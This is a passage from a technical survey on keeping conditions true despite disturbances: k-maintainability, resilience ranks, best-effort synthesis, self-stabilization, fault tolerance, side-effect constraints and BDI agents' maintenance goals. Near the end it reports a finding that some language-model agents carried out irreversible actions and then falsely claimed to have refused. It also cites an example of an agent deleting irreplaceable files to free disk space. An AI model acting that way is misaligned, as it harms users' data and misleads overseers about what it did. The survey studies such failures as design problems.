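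Neider and colleagues illustrate these values with a father who repeatedly asks his daughter Alice to fetch water in a clay jug. If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong, so the resilience is ω + 1. If she sends her brother Bob, their father may get angry. She can bear this any finite number of times but not infinitely many, so the resilience is ω. If she sends her younger brother Charlie, he may drop the jug, and a single accident is a disaster, so the resilience is 1.

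To compute resilience, their algorithm gives rank 0 to the states from which the system loses even without disturbances. It then alternates two updates until no rank changes:

- **Disturbance update.** A state from which a disturbance can lead to a state of rank r gets rank r + 1, unless it already has a lower one.
- **Risk update.** A state gets rank r if the system cannot win from there without risking a visit to a state of rank r or lower. If this is true for several values of r, the state gets the lowest.

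The six-state system illustrates both updates. In the variant with an event from c to f, no control maintains h for any k. Suppose the agent has to reach h and stay there. The dead end g has rank 0, and f gets rank 1 because an event leads from f to g. The agent can still avoid f by going from b to c, so b gets no rank yet. The next disturbance update gives c rank 2, because an event leads from c to f. Every route from b to h now passes through a ranked state, and c has the higher rank, so b also gets rank 2. k-maintainability alone does not distinguish the two routes, but the agent should go to c, because that route fails only after two events, while a single event can ruin the route through f.

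If the game has n states, every rank is less than n and the updates stop after at most 2n rounds. States without a rank have resilience ω or ω + 1. To tell these two cases apart, Neider and colleagues solve a "rigged" version of the game, in which the environment decides before each of the system's moves whether a disturbance occurs. The whole computation requires solving O(n) ordinary games without disturbances.

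The infinite resilience values connect this work to maintenance. If the goal is "always eventually f" and the agent can wait in any state, then S is maintainable for some k exactly when every starting state has resilience of at least ω, because both conditions require that the agent can return to E whenever events stop. The goal of an empty buffer has resilience ω, and the goal of at most two objects in buffer 1 has resilience ω + 1.

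Counting disturbances treats them all alike, which suits events such as insertions. For controllers of continuous systems, *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) instead considers how large a perturbation a controller can tolerate and remain correct. It derives these margins from sets of states that the synthesis algorithm already computes, for four kinds of goal, including "always" and "always eventually".

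### Disturbances that come in groups

A total count of faults never resets, so two faults ten hours apart count as much as two in the same second. In *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults*, Huang, Schewe and colleagues (2012) reset the count after each recovery. They call a system k-resilient if it can survive infinitely many groups of up to k faults, provided it has time to recover between groups.

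They illustrate the difference with an aircraft that flies for 20 hours, with an average of 10 hours between failures and a repair time of 36 seconds. If it can tolerate three failures in total, the chance of a fourth during the flight is 14.3 percent. If it can instead tolerate three failures before it recovers, the chance of a fourth before recovery is about two in a billion. The second chance is so much smaller because the average interval between failures is a thousand times the repair time. The figures also assume that failures are independent, so they do not apply to an adversary or to a common cause that damages several parts at once.

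To find the k-resilient states, Huang and colleagues start with all states that are not errors. In each round, they keep only the states from which the system can stay in the current set until a fault occurs, and can then return to it despite up to k faults in all. They stop when a round removes no states.

For the buffers, let an error be three objects in buffer 1, and let k be 2. One insertion causes an error if buffer 1 already holds two objects, so the first round removes those states. The second round removes the states with one object, because two insertions may occur before the agent can get back to a remaining state. The states with buffer 1 empty stay, since two insertions leave at most two objects there and the agent can then empty the buffer. K_b needs at most four undisturbed steps to do this, with (2, 3) as the worst case. An agent that starts with buffer 1 empty can therefore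 always keep the condition "at most two objects" true, as long as insertions come in groups of at most two with four undisturbed steps after each group. The same condition failed the event-only test, which puts no limit on insertions.

*Resilience to intermittent assumption violations in reactive synthesis* (Ehlers and Topcu, 2014) counts violations of the assumptions under which a controller was designed. According to *DCSYNTH* (2017), k limits the violations that the controller must tolerate in this approach, and a recovery period is a stretch of at least b cycles in which the assumptions hold. This k counts disturbances, whereas the k in k-maintainability counts steps. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) similarly distinguishes its own "k-stabilization", which limits the length of a recovery, from Ehlers and Topcu's bursts of up to k glitches.

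Such counts can also reveal mistakes in a specification. In an example from *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014), a robot has to visit a region one cell away from an obstacle without hitting it. Its controller assumes that the robot moves as commanded, and the designer would expect it to tolerate one violation of this assumption. The analysis showed that it could tolerate five. Adding a missing guarantee to the specification reduced the number to one.

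### Doing one's best when the environment can win

All of these measures compare how much interference an agent can tolerate. A designer may also want to know what the agent should do when the environment could defeat any strategy. Ordinary synthesis, the automatic construction of a strategy from a specification, finds no solution in this case. *Best-Effort Synthesis*, by Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, defines what it means for an agent to do its best in this situation.

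One way to compare strategies is by the environments in which they succeed. An environment is also a strategy, so its behavior may depend on what the agent has done. One strategy is strictly better than another if it achieves the goal in every environment where the other does, and in at least one more. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy is strictly better.

*LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) proves that a best-effort strategy always exists for planning problems with uncertain outcomes. The proof starts with an arbitrary strategy. Wherever that strategy does worse than it could, the proof replaces the rest of it with a continuation that does as well as possible from that point. The limit of these replacements is a best-effort strategy. If some strategy guarantees the goal, the best-effort strategies are exactly those that guarantee it.

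Aminof and colleagues also give a test that applies to one history at a time, where a history is everything that has happened so far. A history is winning if the agent can guarantee the goal from there, pending if the agent can achieve it only with some help from the environment, and losing if the goal cannot be achieved. A strategy is best-effort if, for every history it can get into, it guarantees the goal when the history is winning and keeps the goal possible when the history is pending. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) notes that if the environment's cooperation makes a goal enforceable, a best-effort strategy enforces it.

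Their algorithm computes one strategy that guarantees the goal wherever possible and another that achieves it if the environment cooperates. The agent uses the cooperative strategy only where it can't guarantee success. In the worst case, finding a best-effort strategy takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formulas, the same as ordinary synthesis.

In the buffer example, suppose the goal is for buffer 1 to be empty again and again. Every history in which the agent has followed K_b is pending, because well-timed insertions can prevent the goal, but K_b achieves it if insertions stop. K_b is therefore best-effort. Staying idle is not best-effort, because once an object arrives, an idle agent never moves it and so cannot achieve the goal, although another strategy could.

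This definition does not measure speed. An agent that waits a thousand steps before each move is also best-effort, because buffer 1 will still become empty if insertions stop. K_b isn't strictly better than this agent, since the definition includes even an odd environment that keeps inserting objects if the agent works quickly and stops if it works slowly. A designer who cares about delay still needs a number such as k.

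Conversely, a control can k-maintain a condition without being best-effort. Suppose an agent can enter E either directly or through a state where a repeated event may keep it forever. Both routes give 2-maintainability, but only the direct route is best-effort, because it guarantees that the agent reaches E.

Aminof and colleagues also show that it matters where a designer puts assumptions about the environment. In their example, the Star Wars droid C-3PO has to load boxes onto a ship, at most 30 kilograms per step. His captors will dismantle him if he stops while boxes are waiting, or if he hasn't finished when the ship has to leave. If he sees Luke Skywalker, he will be rescued two steps later. C-3PO cannot guarantee his survival, but if we consider only environments that follow these rules, he keeps loading under a best-effort strategy.

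Now suppose we write the rules into the goal, as "if the environment follows the rules, C-3PO survives until his rescue". The goal is then also met whenever the environment breaks the rules. One environment breaks the rule about idleness by leaving C-3PO alone if he loads nothing in the first step, but follows the rules and dismantles him if he starts work. Because of this environment, no strategy that loads boxes in the first step is strictly better than one that doesn't. A best-effort strategy for the rewritten goal may therefore guarantee that captors who follow the rules dismantle him. Similarly, if a designer writes a limit on the rate of events into the agent's goal, the agent can count it as a success when events exceed the limit.

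### How long the condition lasts after a recovery

None of these guarantees requires the condition to last once the agent has restored it. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) considers both how quickly a condition is restored and how long it then holds. It uses signal temporal logic (STL), whose formulas describe measured quantities and can include time limits. In one example, a self-driving car should stay in its lane. A neighboring vehicle may crowd it out, so requiring it to stay there always is too demanding, but the car should return quickly and then stay in the lane for as long as possible.

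For a condition φ and two time bounds α and β, the resilience formula R requires φ to become true within α and then remain true for at least β. If φ is already true, the recovery time is zero. Only the first recovery counts, so if φ becomes true for less than β, becomes false again and then returns for good, R is false even if the second recovery happens within α.

Chen and colleagues also score each run with a pair of numbers, α minus the recovery time and the duration minus β. Positive numbers mean that the run recovers before its deadline and then keeps the condition true for longer than required. They keep both (2, 5) and (3, 3) as incomparable, since the first run has the longer duration and the second recovers sooner. But they rank (1, 1) above (−2, 3), because the second run recovers two steps too late. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022)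 uses this order to choose between controls.

The duration can distinguish two controls that k-maintainability treats as equal. Suppose the goal is to have at most one object in buffer 1, for which the smallest k is 4. The control that k-CONTROL returns does nothing once the goal holds, while K_b keeps emptying buffer 1. Starting from (3, 0), both reach (1, 2) after two steps. Insertions then arrive at steps 6 and 12. Under the control from k-CONTROL, the first insertion breaks the condition after it has lasted four steps. Under K_b, buffer 1 is empty before each insertion, so the condition has lasted 11 steps and still holds when the record ends at step 13. With α = 4 and β = 5, the control from k-CONTROL scores (2, −1) and K_b scores (2, 6).

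Designers usually want these bounds to apply to every recovery. Chen and colleagues write this as "always R", but that formula is stricter than they intend. When φ is true, R requires it to stay true for β steps from that moment. At the last step before φ fails again, φ stays true for only that one step, so R is false there if β is more than 1. "Always R" therefore rules out any new failure of φ in the period it covers, however quickly the system recovers. Requiring R only when φ is false gives the intended meaning.

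How long a condition can last depends on the time between the events that break it. If these events come T steps apart and recovery takes r steps, the condition holds for T − r steps, so β can be at most T − r. Suppose K_b starts with both buffers empty and gets six steps between insertions. It empties buffer 1 within two steps of each insertion. Each insertion and the six steps after it produce seven states, and buffer 1 is empty in at least five of them.

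The agent also has to notice that something has changed. Alshammari and Bennis (2026), in *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems*, account for this in groups of agents that each see only part of their surroundings. They measure how long the agents take to regain accurate beliefs after a disturbance, how long they then take to return to the best actions, and how long each recovery lasts. For the actions to rest on accurate beliefs throughout, the beliefs must stay accurate while the agents adjust their actions and for as long as those actions have to last.

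In their design, an agent compares its observations with its predictions and revises its beliefs when the error has exceeded a threshold in a set number of recent steps. This keeps a single bad reading from misleading the agent but delays its response to a real change. In the buffer example, an agent that takes three steps to notice each insertion may need five steps instead of two to empty buffer 1. With six steps between insertions, buffer 1 is then certain to be empty in only two of every seven states.

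## What a recovery guarantee leaves unprotected

To k-maintain a condition, a control only has to lead back to E within k undisturbed steps from every state in the closure. It can still break the condition itself, let harm happen before each repair, or do nothing for as long as events keep coming. The guarantee also fails if an event occurs that the designer left out of the model.

### Breaches by the agent itself

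Suppose a system has k + 1 states in a ring, with only one of them in E and no exogenous events. The agent's only action moves the system to the next state, and its control uses that action in every state. The system reaches E within k steps from any state, so the control k-maintains the condition. But the condition holds only 1/(k + 1) of the time. With k = 9, it is false nine tenths of the time, and the agent's own action causes every breach.

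The buffer example allows less of this. The agent's actions never add objects to the system, so it can't return to an earlier state after processing an object. K also gives a single action in each state, so the agent can only cycle by moving one object back and forth between two neighboring states, such as (0, 1) and (1, 0). Buffer 1 is then empty half the time.

The remedy is to require that the agent's own actions never lead out of E. If s is in E and K(s) is defined, every possible outcome of K(s) must also be in E. On the ring, this means the agent must stop once the condition holds. Deleting actions that violate this requirement does not weaken the guarantee (see the section on strict conditions).

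Controls produced directly by k-CONTROL meet the requirement because they have no actions in E. Rules that a designer writes by hand or adds later may violate it. The earlier test for added actions, which requires a count below k in the resulting state, is not enough because it also permits the back-and-forth moves above. The added actions in K_b pass the stricter test because processing an object leaves buffer 1 empty.

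An agent's action can also leave the condition true but allow a later event to break it. If a cleaner unlocks a clean room, the room is still clean, but people can now walk in and dirty it. To prevent this too, a designer can require, as in the section on strict conditions, that the agent's actions never lead out of N, the set of states from which events alone cannot break the condition.

### Self-stabilization, closure and convergence

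The requirement that a system not leave its good states by itself is older than k-maintainability. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, considered a network of machines, each of which can read only its own state and its neighbors' states. At each step, a "daemon" picks one of the machines that may move. The system is self-stabilizing if, whatever state it starts in and whatever the daemon picks, some machine can always move and the system reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves. Dijkstra also required every possible move from a legitimate state to lead to a legitimate state.

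His simplest solution is a ring of machines that each hold a number. With three machines and the numbers 0, 1 and 2, the rules are:

- Machine 0 may move if its number equals machine 2's. It then adds one to its number, and 2 becomes 0.
- Machine 1 may move if its number differs from machine 0's, which it then copies.
- Machine 2 may move if its number differs from machine 1's, which it then copies.

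A state is legitimate if exactly one machine may move. From (0, 0, 0) the system goes to (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and so on, and the right to move travels round the ring like a token. If a fault changes the numbers to (0, 2, 0), all three machines may move. If the daemon then picks machine 1 or machine 2, the next state is legitimate. If it picks machine 0, the system goes to (1, 2, 0), and either of the two possible moves from there leads to a legitimate state. Of the 27 states, 15 are legitimate, and the system returns from each of the other 12 within two moves. The design works for longer rings if each machine can hold at least as many different numbers as there are machines.

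Dijkstra's legitimate states do not quite meet another of his conditions, that any of them can lead to any other, though this does not affect recovery. In (2, 0, 0) only machine 1 may move, so the state is legitimate, but only illegitimate states lead to it.

Dijkstra's machines never stop moving, yet after a recovery the condition stays true until the next fault. On the ring of k + 1 states, the agent also keeps moving, but it leaves E as soon as it gets there. Baral and colleagues regard k-maintainability and Dijkstra's self-stabilization as essentially the same. They list several differences but omit Dijkstra's requirement that every move from a legitimate state lead to another legitimate state, which the control on the ring violates.

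In 1993 Anish Arora and Mohamed Gouda defined fault tolerance in terms of closure and convergence. They call a set of states closed if no step of the program leads out of it. A closed set T converges to a closed set G if every run that starts in T reaches G. A program tolerates a class of faults if some closed set T contains G and converges to G, and no fault in the class leads out of T. T corresponds to the closure in the work on k-maintainability.

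Because G must be closed, an agent can't satisfy this definition by visiting the good states and then leaving. When Baral and colleagues compare convergence with maintainability, they match G with the closure of the goal states. On the ring of k + 1 states, that closure is the whole ring, so converging to it guarantees nothing about E.

### Doing nothing while events keep coming

Suppose an inbox holds up to n messages, and a clerk needs one step to deal with each. Messages that arrive when the inbox is full bounce, but still count as events. If at least one message arrives in every k steps, an event produces at least one of any k consecutive states. The trajectory formula for k-maintainability therefore holds even if the clerk never opens a message.

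The definition does not depend on how often messages arrive. The idle clerk fails it because the control has no action when the inbox is full. The control must contain a complete route to the empty inbox from every state, even if the clerk never gets to finish one.

This still permits a lot of idleness. Suppose the clerk starts work only after three steps without a message, with the state recording how many quiet steps have passed. This clerk empties the inbox within n + 3 undisturbed steps and so (n + 3)-maintains an empty inbox. But if there are never more than three steps between messages, the clerk never handles any of them.

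A clerk who starts at once makes progress between messages. Each new message adds two transitions, its arrival and its removal, so the empty inbox is (n + 2l, l)-supportable. If arrivals make up less than half of all transitions, the clerk regularly empties the inbox.

Lowering k to n stops the clerk from waiting when the inbox is full, but the clerk can still wait three steps when the inbox holds n − 3 messages or fewer. To prevent this, one can require either the shortest safe recovery from each state, which k-CONTROL provides, or supportability for some l greater than zero.

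### Harm before the repair

The definition of k-maintainability does not distinguish among states outside E, so it does not limit how bad a breach may be. *Detectors and Correctors* (Arora and Kulkarni, 1998) describes three kinds of fault tolerance that show what protection is missing. A program with masking tolerance meets its whole specification even while faults occur. A program with fail-safe tolerance never violates the safety part of its specification, but may stop making progress. A program with nonmasking tolerance may do anything at first, as long as it meets its specification from some point on.

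A recovery guarantee is nonmasking. Arora and Kulkarni describe the set T as a limit on how far faults can push a program. Under K_b, T contains all 16 states, so it excludes no buffer state.

A designer can set a tighter boundary by choosing an outer set O of tolerable states and requiring the closure to lie inside it. E may then fail and recover, but O is a strict invariant. To find a suitable control, the designer deletes the agent's actions in all states outside O, removes any such states from E, and runs k-CONTROL. The algorithm then rules out the states outside O and every state from which an event can lead to them.

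If the floor under the two buffers can bear only five objects, (3, 3) is intolerable. Insertions can lead there from (2, 3), (1, 3) and (0, 3), so the algorithm also rules out these three states, even though buffer 1 is empty in (0, 3). K_b is no longer acceptable because it fills buffer 2. A control that processes an object whenever buffer 2 holds two still empties buffer 1 within six steps, and it takes all six from (3, 2).

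| Most objects the floor can bear | Control | Smallest k |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | K_b | 6 |
| 5 | never more than two objects in buffer 2 | 6 |
| 4 | never more than one object in buffer 2 | 6 |
| 3 | none | none |

The first two reductions don't increase the worst-case number of steps. With a limit of three, the agent can never safely move an object to buffer 2, because insertions could then fill buffer 1 and bring the total to four. The outer condition must also pass the event-only test for strict conditions.

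The outer set limits how bad a breach can get, but some harm depends on how long the breach lasts. If the agent never takes the system out of E itself and gets at least k undisturbed steps after each event, each event keeps the system out of E for at most k steps. With k = 6, steps of half a second and ten events an hour, the condition is false for at most 30 seconds an hour. If the agent can take the system out of E itself, there is no such bound, as the ring of k + 1 states shows.

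A repair may do more harm than the breach. In the company database, when one manager, Ruiz, is deleted, the trigger responds by deleting the whole Sales department and the records of Okafor and Lind. An empty database would be consistent too. If the state records only the current tables, no choice of O can exclude this result, because a company without a Sales department is acceptable and the objection is to the deletions that led to it. The designer therefore has to record the agent's deletions in the state or constrain what the agent may change.

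### "Don't disturb" and "restore"

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposes two constraints of this kind for software agents. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to bring disk use below 90 percent, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files it has not backed up.

An agent that satisfies *dont-disturb(C)* never makes C false. Under *restore(C)*, it may make C false temporarily, but C must be true again when its plan ends. Both constraints cover only instances of C that were true when the agent received its command. If C is "the file is compressed", they cover only files that were already compressed. A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the user's command, so the agent must refuse a command that it can't carry out without violating the constraint. The command takes priority over restore constraints.

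Their planner checks every effect of an action before adding the action to a plan. Suppose each file must exist or be on tape, and the planner considers deleting a file that is not on tape. It can add a step that copies the file to tape first, or it can reject the deletion and look for another way to free space. In other cases, the constraint may already be false for the file, or the harmful effect may occur only under a condition that the planner can prevent. Each check takes time proportional to the number of the action's effects times the length of the constraint.

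In the database trigger example, deleting Sales briefly leaves Okafor and Lind without a department, so "don't disturb the rule that each employee's department exists" would forbid the trigger's first step. A "restore" constraint would permit it, because the rule holds again once both records are deleted. To protect the records, the designer has to add "don't disturb the existence of an employee's record". The trigger then needs a different repair, such as making Okafor the acting manager.

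A dont-disturb constraint is stricter than requiring the agent never to leave E, because it also applies while the condition is false. Once buffer 1 holds an object, an agent that is only required never to leave E can still move more objects into the buffer. "Don't disturb any empty place in buffer 1" forbids that. But it may also block a repair that must first make things worse, as the trigger's does.

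Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent is the only cause of change, so their agent never has to repair what others have broken. They considered extending "restore" to everyone's changes, which would come close to a maintenance goal, but saw several difficulties. The agent does not know what other users want, so it may undo changes they made on purpose or tidy up while they are still working. An agent that also had to prevent others from causing harm might spend all its time looking for danger. These objections also apply to a maintenance agent, since under k-maintainability any change that leads out of E is damage to repair.

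### Events missing from the model

In the six-state system, adding one event from c to f leaves no control that maintains h for any k, as the section on specifications explained. If the designer overlooks this event, k-CONTROL returns the route through c and d without warning, because that route is safe in the model it received.

The agent may also fail in a state from which it could still recover. The control from k-CONTROL has no action in f, so after the unforeseen event the agent stops there, although one action would take it to h. The definition constrains the control only within the closure, as Baral and colleagues note, so the designer can add a rule for f without weakening the original guarantee. The agent then reaches h unless the event that leads from f to the dead end g happens first.

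Removing the dead end offers much more protection. If the agent has an action in g that leads to f or h, it can reach h from every state within three undisturbed steps, and the overlooked event no longer prevents recovery. In general, if a control reaches E within k undisturbed steps from every state of the system, it k-maintains E whatever events occur, because any event leads to one of these states. The designer then doesn't need a complete list of events.

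K_b has this property with k = 6. A visitor could put objects in buffer 2 or move them back to buffer 1, and the guarantee would still hold. Dijkstra's definition requires recovery from every state, so his machines need no information about what kind of fault occurred.

The protection covers only events that lead to states in the model. If the device that moves objects from buffer 1 to buffer 2 jams, the system enters a state that is not among the 16, because M12 is no longer possible. Arora and Kulkarni argue that designers can represent all faults, including permanent ones and crashes, as actions that change the state. For the buffers, we can add a variable that records whether the device is jammed. If the agent can't repair the device, every jammed state with an object in buffer 1 is a dead end. A jam followed by an insertion can lead to such a state even when both buffers start empty,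 so no control exists for any k. If the agent has a repair that takes four steps, the smallest k rises from 6 to 10.

### Losses that no action can undo

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) studies dead ends that language-model agents cause themselves when they change files, databases and other parts of their environment. An action causes goal loss if some sequence of actions could have reached the goal before it but none can afterwards. Wang assumes that only the agent changes the environment and that each action has one possible result.

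That assumption makes the definition too lenient where events can occur. In the six-state system, moving from b to f does not cause goal loss, because one more action leads from f to h. k-CONTROL still rules out f because of the event that may occur there. For a maintenance goal, an action is safe only if the agent can still recover after every sequence of events that may follow.

Wang also calculates how the risk accumulates. Let π_t be the probability that the agent loses the goal at step t, given that it has not done so before. The probability that it keeps the goal for H steps is the product of 1 − π_t over those steps. The probability that it never loses the goal is above zero only if every π_t is less than 1 and their sum is finite.

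A maintenance goal has no last step, so an agent that runs a small constant risk of breaking it at each step will eventually break it. With a risk of 0.1 percent per step, the agent has a 37 percent chance of keeping the goal for 1,000 steps and less than a 1 percent chance of keeping it for 5,000. By contrast, an agent whose risk starts at 10 percent and halves at each step has an 81 percent chance of never breaking the goal. With the outer set O from above, the agent's modelled risk is exactly zero, because the control never takes an action that may lead to a state the algorithm has ruled out.

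Without a complete list of states, a designer can't compute which actions cause goal loss, and may instead ask whether the agent can undo each action. According to *POLAR* (2026), an action is reversible in classical planning if some sequence of actions restores the previous state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation takes too many resources. Before the agent starts, it rates each task by the tools available for that task.

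Whether an action can be undone is a poor guide to whether it makes a goal unreachable. In the buffer example, the agent can never undo Proc because it cannot create objects. This does no harm if the goal is to keep buffer 1 empty, and the agent needs Proc to clear full buffers. But if buffer 1 should never be empty, processing the last object in the system makes recovery impossible. A rating based on tools alone puts Proc in the same class in both cases.

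Outside events can also prevent the agent from undoing an action. Suppose the agent moves an object from buffer 1 to buffer 2, changing the state from (3, 0) to (2, 1). The opposite action, M21, would normally reverse this, but it is impossible if an insertion fills buffer 1 first. Systems that record an agent's actions and reverse them after a failure, such as SagaLLM and STRATUS, which *POLAR* describes, can run into this problem wherever others can change the same environment.

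Such systems also act only after something has gone wrong, whereas Weld and Etzioni's planner tests each action before adding it to a plan. The order matters when an action can't be undone. In tests of language-model agents that should have declined a task, *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that some carried out irreversible actions and then claimed to have refused.

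## Combining a maintenance goal with the agent's other goals

A k-maintaining control maintains a single condition, but most agents have other goals too. A Mars rover that has to keep its battery charged could meet that goal by never leaving the charging depot, but its operators want it to visit rocks. In principle, a designer can put all the goals into one model and compute a single control, but each state must then include which goals are still unmet. *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses a rover on a grid of 20 × 20 cells with a battery of 40 units, which gives 16,400 combinations of position and charge. If the rover also has 15 places to visit, each either visited or not, there are more than 537 million states.

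Agent programmers often avoid such models by writing separate plans for each goal and letting the agent combine them while it runs. A popular family of languages for this follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A BDI agent has beliefs about the world, goals (its desires) and a library of plans. Its intentions are the plans it has committed to. Each plan specifies which goal it serves and what the agent must believe before using it. For example, in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012), walking is a reasonable plan for getting to a place if the place is near.

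### What the agent does with a maintenance goal

Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, define a maintenance goal by four conditions: the condition to maintain, the context in which the goal applies, a success condition and a failure condition. For example, a rover might have the goal of keeping its battery above 30 percent whenever it is away from its base. The goal ends successfully when no high-priority targets are left, and it fails if the battery stops working.

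While the condition holds, the agent monitors it and works on its other goals. If the agent believes the condition has become false, it adopts a recovery goal, such as stopping to recharge from its solar cells. If the condition still holds but the agent predicts a breach, it adopts a preventive goal, such as driving more slowly or postponing some targets. A maintenance goal is reactive if the agent acts on it only after a breach, and proactive if the agent also acts when it predicts one. Harland and colleagues adapted this life cycle from *On proactivity and maintenance goals* (Duff, Harland and Thangarajah, 2006). Yadav and Sardina observed in 2012 that almost all BDI platforms, including JACK, Jason and Jadex, supported only reactive maintenance goals.

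These rules describe what the agent will try, and they give a weaker guarantee than a k-maintaining control. If a recovery goal fails, the agent tries again, and it may also give up the maintenance goal. It can suspend the goal too, and then it stops monitoring the condition and abandons any repair in progress. Harland and colleagues assume that repairs typically succeed, whereas k-CONTROL returns a control only if repair is possible from every state in the closure.

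In most BDI languages, plans that react to events, such as a repair plan, do not belong to any particular goal. In *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, Bordini and Hübner extend the plan model so that a plan for a goal can also contain reactions to events. The rover's response to a low battery could then be part of its plan for a trip. Bordini and Hübner implemented this in the agent languages Jason and ASTRA and report that it can run efficiently. They call any goal-directed behavior "proactive", even if it involves no prediction.

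### What prediction saves

An agent with a reactive goal gets no warning, so the goal's threshold has to leave enough time for the repair. In the grid that Wu and colleagues use, the depot is in the center and each move uses one unit of charge. The farthest cell is 20 moves away, and the reactive condition is that the battery holds more than 20 units. The proactive condition is that the battery holds more units than the rover needs to return from its current cell.

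Suppose the depot is at column 10 and row 10, and the rover must visit (18, 10), (18, 18) and (10, 18) in that order. With the reactive condition, the battery falls to 20 units when the rover is at (14, 18), four moves short of the last place. The rover drives 12 moves back to the depot, recharges, and then drives eight moves to the last place, using 40 units in all. With the proactive condition, it visits all three places in 24 moves and reaches the last with 16 units left, eight moves from the depot.

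The proactive condition is almost the same as the recoverable set from the section on strict conditions. Let E contain the states with more than 20 units, and suppose recharging takes one step. From a state outside E, the rover can return to E exactly when it has at least as many units as it needs moves to reach the depot, and the return then takes at most 21 steps. The reactive rule therefore 21-maintains E. The proactive rule does not depend on E and keeps the rover inside the recoverable set, so the rover can travel farther between charges. Read literally, "more units than moves" would keep the rover out of the one corner 20 moves away, where it would arrive with exactly 20 units, but having at least as many units as moves is enough to get back to the depot.

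Wu and colleagues compared four methods on this grid, with up to 15 randomly chosen places to visit, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Two of the methods come from Duff and colleagues' 2006 paper:

- **Reactive.** When the battery falls to the threshold, the rover must drive to the depot and recharge before it does anything else.
- **Proactive.** Before each visit, the rover estimates how much charge the visit will take, and it recharges first if the condition would fail on the way.

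The other two use Wu and colleagues' own scheduler, SA_M, one with the reactive condition and one with the proactive condition. SA_M uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs random simulations of possible action sequences and picks the action that led to the best results.

All four methods reached every place, so the comparison is of battery use. The 2006 reactive method used the most charge, followed by the 2006 proactive method, the reactive version of SA_M, and the proactive version of SA_M. The gap between the 2006 proactive method and both versions of SA_M grew with the number of places. Because even the reactive version of SA_M used less charge than the 2006 proactive method, planning the visits and the recharging together saved more than prediction alone. The 2006 method could not plan them together because it assumed that preventive measures do not interact with the agent's other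 intentions.

Prediction adds computation, since SA_M runs 1,000 simulations (100 iterations of 10) each time the agent decides what to do next. Wu and colleagues report battery use but not computing time. Prediction also requires knowing how much charge the agent's plans will use. Where the agent cannot know this, Wu and colleagues recommend a reactive goal with a cautious threshold, such as 20 percent.

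SA_M also relaxes what a reactive goal requires by letting the agent pursue its other goals after a breach and repair the condition later. In the example, the rover at (14, 18) has 20 units and needs 12 to get back, so it could first visit the last place, four moves away, and reach the depot with eight units left. This keeps the rover in the recoverable set, but the reactive condition itself does not limit how long the agent may postpone the repair.

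### When something else can drain the battery

In this test, only the rover's own moves drain the battery, so the rover can easily meet the goal strictly by standing still, and all the difficulty comes from its other goals. Suppose that dust storms can also drain the battery, one unit at a time. In the model of Baral and colleagues, any number of these events may occur between two moves, so a storm could empty the battery anywhere. Then no control that lets the rover leave the depot would k-maintain E for any k.

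A designer who knows that storms drain at most five units per trip can add a margin by raising the reactive threshold from 20 to 25 units, or by making the proactive condition require five more units than the way back uses. The margin shortens the rover's range even on days without storms. With the reactive rule, the rover turns back after 15 moves. With the proactive rule, it can reach places up to 17 moves away, where it has 23 units left and needs 22.

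### Ruling out actions by looking ahead

A maintenance goal can also restrict the agent's choice among its ordinary actions, without adding work. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2007) argue that an agent must look ahead to be sure of satisfying its maintenance goals, and define what such goals mean in terms of this lookahead. Before acting, the agent checks which actions would lead to a violation and chooses only among the rest.

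How much this guarantees depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the rover's battery must never be empty outside the depot, and waiting uses one unit of charge per step because the rover has to keep itself warm. A rover that looks only one step ahead rejects an action if it would use the last unit. By then, the rover may be 12 moves from the depot, and every action it has left breaks the condition. To be safe on this grid, it has to look up to 20 steps ahead. There are more than a trillion sequences of 20 moves but only 16,400 states, so it is better to compute the safe states in advance with the procedure from the section on strict conditions, which removes every state from which a breach can be forced.

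Sometimes the maintenance goals rule out every way of reaching an achievement goal. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk consider revising the achievement goal in that case. For example, with a battery of 30 units, the rover cannot visit a rock 16 moves away and return, because the round trip takes 32 units. Its operators could change the goal to photographing the rock from 15 moves away. The maintenance goal takes priority over the achievement goal, as Weld and Etzioni's "don't disturb" constraints take priority over a user's command.

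Lookahead cannot guarantee a condition that fails the event-only test, which still needs a recovery plan.

Hindriks, van der Hoek and van Riemsdijk (2009) later extended GOAL, another agent language, with goals about how the world develops over time and a new mechanism for choosing actions. In *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff write several types of goal as formulas of linear-time temporal logic. To state k-maintainability in this form, a programmer would in general need the marks from the section on specifications.

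### Reactive goals in BDI-ATLES

Yadav and Sardina developed a logic, BDI-ATLES, for working out what agents can achieve with given plans and goals. It extends alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), in which a formula states that a group of agents can make something true whatever the other agents do. In BDI-ATLES, the formula also lists the plans and goals of some of the agents. Each of these agents may take an action only if one of its plans recommends that action in the current state for a goal not yet achieved. If no plan applies, the agent does nothing.

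A designer could list the rover's plans for driving to the depot and refueling, together with the goal of keeping its fuel above a threshold. The designer could then check whether the rover can always avoid running out of fuel.

The type of goal determines how much computation this takes. An achievement goal disappears once the agent achieves it, so the algorithm has to record which goals are still open. With ten goals, it needs up to 1,024 copies of each state, and its running time is exponential in the number of goals and agents. A reactive maintenance goal returns whenever its condition fails, so the state alone determines which goals are open. Yadav and Sardina prove that the check then takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the formula. This is the best one can expect, because ATL without plans and goals is already P-complete, as is the problem that k-CONTROL solves.

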